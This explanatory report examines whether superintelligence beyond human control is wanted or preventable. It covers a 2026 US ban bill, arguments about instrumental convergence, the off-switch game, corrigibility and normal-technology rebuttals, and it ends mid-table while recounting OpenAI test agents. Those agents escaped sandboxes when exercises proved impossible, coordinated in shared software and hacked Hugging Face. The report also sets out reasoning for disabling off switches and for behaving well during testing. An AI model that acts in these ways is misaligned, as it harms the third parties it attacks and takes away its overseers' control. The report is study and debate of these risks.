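# Superintelligence outside human control: whether society wants it, and whether society can choose

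## The question and the words in it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Some companies say they aim to build one, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed to outlaw it. One of them, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, asked in an Associated Press interview on 23 September whether "we really want to develop a super intelligence" that, once smarter than people, "could act independently of human control". He answered, "I don't think we do."

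The interview appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The same day, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas presented the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. A ban in this sense stays in force unless a later law lifts it, while a pause ends when stated conditions are met.

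The bill was a response to a series of incidents that summer. When the two lawmakers announced it on 3 September, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. The largest case involved more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).

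Because Sanders says "could", he does not need to show that superintelligence would escape human control, only that nobody can rule it out. He had used similar wording in a post on X on 3 September, describing superintelligence as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill differ on how likely the bad outcome is. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

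### Five claims in one question

The question of whether we want superintelligence outside human control rests on five claims, and people who reject Sanders's answer differ over which of the claims they reject.

1. People can build a superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of the industry, does not think current progress shows it: Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, saw no evidence that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the model then causing alarm, was "an important step towards broad superintelligence".
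2. It could escape human direction. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, works on the premise that engineers can make such a system safe by design.
3. An escape would be bad. Anyone who would willingly give the future over to AI disputes this, a position that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Zvi, in *AI #197*, discusses under the name "handoverism" and rejects.
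4. "We" do not want it. President Trump says he wants to encourage superintelligence, according to Casar in the sponsors' press release, which ran as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.
5. Not wanting it is enough to prevent it. Opponents of sweeping restrictions reply that China would carry on while the United States slowed down.

Sanders does not hold the fifth claim in its simple form. He told the Associated Press that avoiding the most dangerous kinds of AI would ultimately take cooperation with China, and he compared this to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill directs the US government to seek international agreements. Without such an agreement, a person can accept the other four claims and still expect someone to build superintelligence.

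His "we" is also ambiguous. In the September release, he said that the American people "and people throughout the world" must determine the future of humanity, and he contrasted them with a handful of technology owners. At present, whoever has the money, chips and staff decides whether to build superintelligence. This much smaller group is also a "we", and it does want superintelligence. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $30 billion in February 2025, when it had no product.

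### Superintelligence, AGI, alignment, corrigibility

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to any mind that far outperforms human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". Because the definition requires such breadth, it excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster, and it would exclude a system that outdid every living mathematician but could not run a business. A superintelligence need not be a single machine. Bostrom also considered a collective form, in which many separate systems communicate and coordinate so well that together they far surpass any one of them.

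The definition doesn't mention control. A system could meet it and still do exactly as people ask, and one that falls well short of it could still escape its operators' control. Sanders's question combines superintelligence with being outside human control, and much of the dispute is over whether the two belong together.

Others use the word differently. The sponsors' bill also covers any AI capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, and Trump told the United Nations the day before Sanders's interview that artificial intelligence as a whole would be renamed "super intelligence". This report uses Bostrom's meaning unless otherwise noted.

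Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means an AI system that roughly matches human performance across most cognitive work. OpenAI claims to be close to AGI or past it, and announced GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of an "AGI era", in the words of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The claim is open to dispute because "roughly" and "most" are imprecise.

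The philosopher David Chalmers argued in three steps that AI could go beyond AGI. First, the brain is a mechanical system, so other materials should be able to reproduce what it does. Second, blind evolution produced human intelligence, which makes it more likely that engineers working on purpose can produce it too. Third, people can generally improve on a new technology, especially one that helps design its own successor. Hardware speed adds to the case, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles, though a cycle is not equivalent to a thought. These arguments support the possibility in principle. They don't establish when it might happen or, as Marcus stresses, that today's methods lead there.

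Two more terms concern how a system behaves, whatever its ability. Alignment means making an AI system's aims match those its designers or users intend. Corrigibility means that a system does not act to prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down.

If a developer gets a system's aims almost right, whoever notices the mistake can repair it if the system is corrigible. An incorrigible system acts to prevent changes to its aims, so the mistake stays. Corrigibility is therefore insurance against imperfect alignment, but it does not guarantee good results. A perfectly corrigible system carries out the wishes of whoever controls it, and that person may be foolish or tyrannical.

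### Control, and two ways to be without it

Human control is people's ability to stop, correct and direct a system, and to know what it is doing. A shopkeeper who lets an AI agent order her stock can stop it by closing its account. If it orders too many lemons, she can correct it by changing the rule that led to the purchase. She directs it by deciding what the shop will sell and how much the agent may spend, and she understands what it is doing as long as she knows what it ordered and why.

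These abilities can fail separately. A shopkeeper who has stopped reading the order book can still switch the agent off, but she won't know when she should. OpenAI was in a similar position in July. According to Sanders's office, the company took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. Or the shopkeeper may understand the agent perfectly but be unable to switch it off without closing the shop, because her suppliers will now deal only with it. Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer stop, correct or direct an AI system. It can happen gradually, as in the lemon shop, or overnight, as it might in a laboratory.

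"Acts independently of human control" can mean either that people try to direct a system and fail, or that they could direct it but have chosen not to.

Sanders seems to mean failure to direct, since his September release refers to companies "losing control" of their technology. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the same kind of failure when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge. The finding is only that this was plausible, and only for a minimal deployment. Starting one also falls far short of keeping it running while the company tries to shut it down.

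People can choose not to direct an AI even if it never rebels. The shopkeeper's agent would obey any instruction, but she has stopped giving instructions because its orders are better than hers. Zvi expects "very strong forces pushing towards a handover" of this kind once a superintelligence exists, because he thinks every known alternative is worse in some way.

Better alignment helps against a system that ignores its instructions, but it does little against delegation. It may well speed delegation up, because people hand more over to a system they trust. A voter who wants human control might therefore have to oppose a system that works as promised. Delegation can also turn into an inability to control the system, if people have lost the skill or the means by the time they want to direct it again.

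### AI at the end of 2026

The three large American developers replaced their leading models within ten days in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, and the last of Google's three new Gemini 4 models to 18 November.

At their best, these systems can do startling things. According to Anthropic's account in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, one of its engineers gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents that wrote, tested and reviewed code. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own windows, login screen and file storage. Anthropic chose this example itself. The same article reports that Fable 5.2 scored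 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of programming by agents, compared with 56.3% for the previous version. In mathematics, Zvi, in *AI #196*, credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems, which generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, but one commentator's report is not enough to settle a claim of that size.

AI models do less well at ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

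The technology writer Ramez Naam finds a similar gap inside the AI companies. The usual measure is a time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026 at an 80% success rate. At the same success rate, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He blames benchmark design, which favours clean tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Much of the gap remains unexplained, because estimates extrapolated from the benchmark are 33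 times the company's own figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast in public models and getting harder to measure.

Those abilities matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. METR investigated how far this has gone at Anthropic. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other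 inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts because Anthropic had METR redact some of the key findings.

Forecasts of superintelligence vary accordingly. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the 2061 date deserves little weight now, but it shows how widely informed opinion can differ.

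The evidence for the fast and slow views conflicts less than their conclusions do. A company can double the pace of its research with systems that do many short tasks under supervision, but superintelligence within a year would probably require systems that complete long research projects unaided. Naam estimates that the length of task AI reliably completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts require.

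## Why a system smarter than people might stop taking direction

Whether superintelligence is one year away or forty, the case for expecting it to escape human control is the same. It has four premises.

1. People could not reliably check its work. A system that outperformed them in nearly every field would produce plans, code and arguments whose flaws they could not find in time.
2. Training would not fully fix its aims. Developers reward behaviour they can observe, and different aims can produce the same behaviour.
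3. For almost any aim, it helps to stay switched on, to keep the aim unchanged and to have plenty of resources. A system that plans ahead would therefore have a reason to keep people from stopping or correcting it.
4. It would think faster and plan better than the people trying to stop it, so they would probably lose.

A system has an "aim", as the word is used here, if its behaviour steers towards the same outcome from many different starting points, as a chess program's moves steer towards checkmate. The system doesn't have to be conscious or wish anyone harm for the argument to hold.

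Unintended aims, and the usefulness of staying switched on to pursue them, would give the system a motive to resist people. Its speed and the difficulty of checking what it does would give it the means. The argument needs both, and its four premises apply only if people can build a system smarter than themselves. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects that assumption in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*: "We have no idea how to create such machines."

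### From Turing to Aguirre

Alan Turing warned in a 1951 radio talk, which *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes, that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". He supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, added the idea of recursive self-improvement, which he called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the machine that set one off would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*). That is a large condition, because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would be able to build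 superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but they still could not do so by 2023.

Neither Turing nor Good explained why a machine would resist being switched off. Omohundro (2008) did in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their aims against change and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a few instrumental goals serve "almost all possible final goals" (LessWrong Wiki, *Basic AI drives*). An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money.

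The argument's two best-known images come from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. One is a robot that must fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. The other is what he calls the gorilla problem. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes him defining it as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines that are substantially more intelligent. People bear gorillas no grudge, but gorillas' survival depends on what people decide. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, using chimpanzees as his example, points out a limit to the comparison in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). People will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas apes did not build humans.

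Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that this control over the building process is worth little. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies heavily on the premise about training. It argues that engineers grow a modern AI system more than they design it, and it uses natural selection to show what can go wrong. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes. Sweet food provided energy, so humans came to like sweetness, and later they invented sweeteners that provide no energy. No one could easily have predicted the sweeteners from the selection pressure, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the aims of a superintelligence to be as hard to predict from its training. They limit the claim in their title to superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding.

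Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) goes further. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He breaks meaningful human control into five abilities: to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people would lose these even if alignment succeeded perfectly, because the system would think too fast for any human to follow. In his view, a superintelligence would absorb power rather than give it to its owner as a tool does, so the race to build one would only decide which company or country introduces it. But he thinks formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and strengthened in small steps, might in theory remain under control.

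### Work that people cannot check

Checking work is often much easier than doing it. Anyone can confirm that a finished sudoku is right, and a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof even if it could never have found the proof. The premise is about work that has no such test. The engineer who asked Claude Fable 5.2 for an operating system can boot the result and click on its windows, but somebody would have to understand all the code to know that the model's agents left no security hole in it, by accident or on purpose.

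In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) make the much stronger claim that a complete check is impossible even in principle. They build on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can determine this correctly for every program and input.

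Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm checker that takes any program and any input and always reports, after a finite time, whether running the program on that input would harm people. Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if that run finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so the checker could be used to determine whether T halts on I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so the perfect harm checker can't exist. To connect this with AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world.

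The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. It rules out any single procedure that judges every possible program correctly, but people can still know that some particular programs are safe. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will harm no one.

A problem that no general procedure can solve may still be solvable in particular cases, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as it can before halting. No general procedure can pick out busy beavers, and when they wrote their paper, about 40 programs with only five internal states were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still unsolvable, and some six-state programs remain unresolved. At least one of those looks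 about as hard as famous open problems in number theory.

The proof also depends on an unusually strict standard for the guard. Alfonseca and colleagues define a containable system as one for which some strategy blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one. The guard's task is far easier if he may block harmless actions when in doubt. He could refuse to run anything, which is safe but useless, or run only programs from a restricted class that he knows how to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers already verify such programs, for instance in train scheduling, but argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not fit inside so narrow a class. That may well be true, but the theorem does not prove it.

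Intelligence plays no part in the proof either. It also applies to the apps on a phone, which people run daily without any formal guarantee, as the authors note. The proof is about predicting what a program will do, but a person can stop a program after an hour without having predicted what it would do in the second hour. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey that treats powerful AI as uncontainable, grants that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

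The survey has a better argument against simply locking a system up. David Chalmers thought a box that let no information out would be "impossible, or at least pointless", because people build such a system to use its answers. They then have to judge those answers, and no one can currently prove that a neural network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers will never give a harmful one. This practical limit supports the premise better than computability theory does.

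### Aims that training leaves open

Developers train a modern model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing down its aims. A model can score well with an aim nobody intended. One agent that learned to play a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race.

Everyone could see the boat's failure, but the problem is worse when two aims lead to the same behaviour throughout training. An assistant that aims to help its users and one that aims to win their approval will act alike for as long as users can tell good help from bad. Once the work is too difficult for users to judge, the two assistants will act differently, but no score will show the difference. Support for the premise about checking therefore also supports the premise about training.

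Max Harms, who works on AI safety, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that virtually every training run, whatever its purpose, rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not getting shut down, because a model that gives up halfway scores badly.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, replies that engineers need not leave a system's aims to chance. He proposes machines that choose their actions by working out which ones best satisfy explicit objectives. These objectives would include guardrails, so a system could not select an action that broke them. If someone builds such machines, the premise becomes much weaker, though a person must still write "don't hurt anyone" in a form that covers situations nobody foresaw. His proposal also does little to address the systems that companies are selling in 2026, which are mostly large language models.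 LeCun considers these a dead end, partly because they have no such objectives to inspect.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect misaligned systems to fail long before anyone trusts them with much. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal if it took the order literally. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less consequential work, so a machine that literal would not be given important tasks.

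This probation works against incompetence but less well against deception. A system that behaves well during testing because good behaviour leads to more freedom later would pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they note that the people looking for it have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals and use other AI systems as detectors. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero, but research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's path, but no superintelligence exists yet, and researchers could observe one only after someone had built it.

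### Why a coffee robot would guard its off switch

Russell's robot has only one aim, to deliver a cup of coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 99% of the time. If it can disable the switch with no downside, it succeeds every time. A system that picks the plan most likely to deliver the coffee will therefore disable the switch. It has no survival instinct and would stop protecting itself once the coffee was delivered.

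The same reasoning applies to other forms of correction. If people change the robot's aim to delivering tea, it will deliver less coffee, so its current aim gives it a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their aims this way. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he adds that a system could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing any one mattered less. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with the wrong aims would also have a reason to reduce people's power, since people might use that power to disable or repair it.

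LeCun thinks people who make this argument are projecting human nature onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that the urge to survive and dominate comes from evolution, particularly that of social primates, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. Many intelligent people have no wish to rule others. In a public exchange with Russell that year, he added that the coffee robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended aim with no safeguards.

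The point about domination is right, but it doesn't defeat the argument, because the coffee robot guards its switch without any urge to dominate. Russell gave a similar answer. If a machine is rewarded only for coffee, a human has a small chance of switching it off, and a button can disable the human, then the machine's best plan includes pressing the button. LeCun's point about limited tasks is a stronger objection. A robot whose goal ends when it delivers the coffee has a motive to resist for only five minutes, which gives it little reason to make long-term plans.

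Instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to resist control, but the risks of resisting can outweigh it. If tampering with the switch carried a 5% chance of discovery and immediate shutdown, the coffee robot would do better to leave it alone and accept the 1% risk. More generally, Carlsmith assumes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that a rational system tries to take over only if it sees some realistic chance of success. Omohundro described the tendencies he identified as ones that would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

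### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, including Russell, answered with a game-theory model in which a human has an off switch and a robot can disable the switch. The robot moves first. It can act on its plan without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

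If the human never makes mistakes, the robot never loses by waiting for the human to decide whether to switch it off. The human will let a good plan go ahead and stop a bad one, which is what the robot wants too because it shares the human's interests. When the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than acting, because the robot learns which it is from the human's decision.

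People do make mistakes, and a simplified version with numbers shows what happens then. Say that the plan is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and that the AI thinks it is good with probability p, which is at least one half. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

Now let the human judge wrongly at rate e, whichever kind of plan it is. A good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one slips through with probability e, so deferring is worth

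10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

Deferring beats acting when 10p − 10e is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to 1 − p > e. Here 1 − p is the AI's chance of being wrong and e is the human's, so the AI defers only while it is more likely than the human to be wrong.

| AI's confidence in its plan (p) | Human error rate (e) | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
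| 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 9 | 9.3 | Defer |

With a human who errs one time in ten, the AI stops deferring once its confidence passes 90%. If the human errs less often, the AI defers again, as the last row shows. But a more capable system should usually be right more often, which lowers 1 − p, while its plans get harder for people to judge, which raises e. Both changes push even a benevolent system towards acting alone.

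The original model has the same trade-off, but it represents the robot's beliefs as a bell curve and assumes the human errs mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the human is obviously right. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't offer the toddler a big red button. The worry about superintelligence is that it would have as much reason to ignore all of us as the car has to ignore the toddler.

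The game's biggest assumption is that the AI shares the human's aims. Suppose instead that the AI has some other aim, by which its plan is certainly worth 10, and that the human will allow the plan with probability 0.6. Acting without waiting for permission is then worth 10 to the AI, while waiting is worth 6 and could never be worth more than 10, however wise the human is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot also gains nothing by waiting when the human's choice is unrelated to the plan's value. The game therefore offers a way to avoid instrumental convergence only if the developer has already got the AI to aim at what people want.

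The off-switch game also assumes that the human can see how good the plan is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit with a model in which chance sets the plan's value first and only the human sees it. When people can't check a system's work, the situation is nearly the reverse, because the system can probably judge its plan better than they can.

Two more simplifications in the game make deference look easier than it would be. The first is that the robot loses nothing by waiting, whereas a very fast system might lose a lot while a person thinks. The second is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. According to the paper, a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to proceed.

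They also found that a robot designed to be less sure of itself than the evidence warrants accepts correction more readily but does its job worse. This loss in performance gets steeper as the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Designing for correction

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten thought puzzles of this kind were pointless, arguing that a system far beyond human understanding will defeat any trick in its design, and a lesser one already has an ordinary off switch. Another reader gave the corrigibility researcher's answer, that the goal is a system that *wants* people to be able to switch it off. Such a system would not look for a way around the switch, however clever it was.

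In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to design aims that would lead a system to let people switch it off. One method adjusts the system's values so that it gains nothing by staying on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later wrote that this leaves the system at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent system has no reason to resist being switched off, but it also has no reason to keep the switch, and would remove it if doing so saved a little electricity.

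It is also not enough for a system to obey its off switch. A chatbot could steer the conversation so that its user never asks it to stop, or could stop when asked and carry on in a new window. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a stricter property called shutdown instructability, which requires the system to follow instructions and not to inappropriately influence the person giving them. They prove that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. This gives engineers a more precise goal, but they still have no training method that reliably achieves it.

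Harms proposes giving a system corrigibility as its only aim, with no moral values or harmlessness rules. He thinks earlier attempts failed because they added obedience as a limit on some other purpose, such as making the world good, and any other purpose gives the system reasons to resist shutdown. A system with no other purpose would not have this conflict. As with any perfectly corrigible system, the results would be only as good as the person in charge. The proposal also requires training a system to have one exact aim, which Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows how to do.

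### Speed, strategy and power

Aguirre explains the advantage in speed with a story about a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the pace of her own company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff live through 400, or more than two weeks. They are loyal but can't wait for her, so they find well-meaning ways to work around her until she signs what she is given. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, found the analogy "quite persuasive". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies developing advanced AI. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes a still larger gap, with AI systems running hundreds of times faster than people and joining into groups more effective than any human organisation.

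Even for a system devoted to serving people, serving them well may be hard to reconcile with taking direction from them if it is much smarter than they are. In *Ant aligned humans*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines people who exist to do what ants want, in terms ants would understand. One group of these people fails to prevent a disease they could have stopped if they had spent time learning about the world. To be useful to the ants, they needed freedom to pursue things no ant would have asked for.

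Narayanan and Kapoor reject this picture because they think the concern should be power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which isn't the same as intelligence. Modern humans have about the same brains as their distant ancestors, but could be called superintelligent by comparison because of their tools and accumulated knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. They accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely, but argue that capability must first lead to power, and power must then lead to loss of control. They say people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step, and so rely on alignment to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining power.

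Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from ordinary engineering and don't require the overseer to be smarter than the system, just as a bank's auditors don't need to be better at trading than its traders. The methods include audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt operations past a set threshold, actions that people can reverse, and "least privilege", the security rule that nobody gets more access than the job requires. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also monitor stronger ones. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that needs it, and people keep control of the whole.

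Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. They have made predictions that could prove them wrong: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For the second prediction, they do not count experiments in which a chatbot talks volunteers into giving a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity unprompted.

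The case against Narayanan and Kapoor starts with chess, where they admit that a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few important tasks resemble chess. If most come to, "people using AI" will mean people approving what AI proposes, and their preferred comparison, between AI and people using AI, will no longer be reassuring. That comparison also assumes that the AI helping people is trustworthy, which the premise about training puts in doubt. Limits on access work only where someone imposes them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to ensure that someone does, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. But they concede that human approval of every step tends to become a rubber stamp or lose out to less safe methods, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

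Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), after hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They write that the AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they offer their own view as "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities".

One objection to Good's intelligence explosion is that a system about to build a stronger successor would have a control problem of its own. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that a machine built to make paperclips would decline to switch on a machine that accumulates power, because the new machine would use every resource to gain more power and none to make paperclips. A successor that was more dangerous to humans would also be more dangerous to its maker. The argument assumes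 that the maker understands the risk and can't solve it. A system that had worked out how to align its successor with itself would go ahead. A careless system might also go ahead, since human developers face the same problem and have not stopped.

### Which premises survive

The strongest of these arguments is that a system is more likely to achieve its goals if it stays on and unaltered. This gives systems that plan towards outcomes a reason to resist shutdown or changes, though good design or a low chance of success may outweigh that reason. Much practical work is hard to check, though no theorem shows that all of it is. Training doesn't guarantee that a system will have the aims its developers intended, but Yudkowsky and Soares need a stronger claim than that to show that disaster is nearly certain. The weakest argument is that a smarter system would have an advantage in speed and strategy,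 because what it can do depends on the access people give it, and they can limit that access.

Several premises can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true. Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps hold: 65% that building capable planning systems becomes feasible by 2070, 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, 40% that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use, 65% that some of these seek power in seriously damaging ways, 40% that this permanently disempowers humanity, and 95% that such an outcome is a catastrophe. The product is about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

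Soares reviewed the report and, using the same six steps, arrived at an estimate of more than 75%. He and Carlsmith largely agreed on whether people would build such systems. Their estimates differed mainly because they disagreed about how hard the systems would be to align and how well the rest of the world would cope if someone failed.

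## What recent incidents and experiments show about human control

Carlsmith and Soares could not draw on any real cases of AI agents breaking out of a developer's control when they made their estimates. Several have occurred since the summer of 2026, and the largest began with a routine test at OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag. On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on the exercises. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

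Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July they found that they could leave messages for one another in shared company software. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

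According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. The company says none of this affected its customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The table lists what the agents did alongside what people did, using dates from OpenAI and the METR investigators.

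| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this late in the month |
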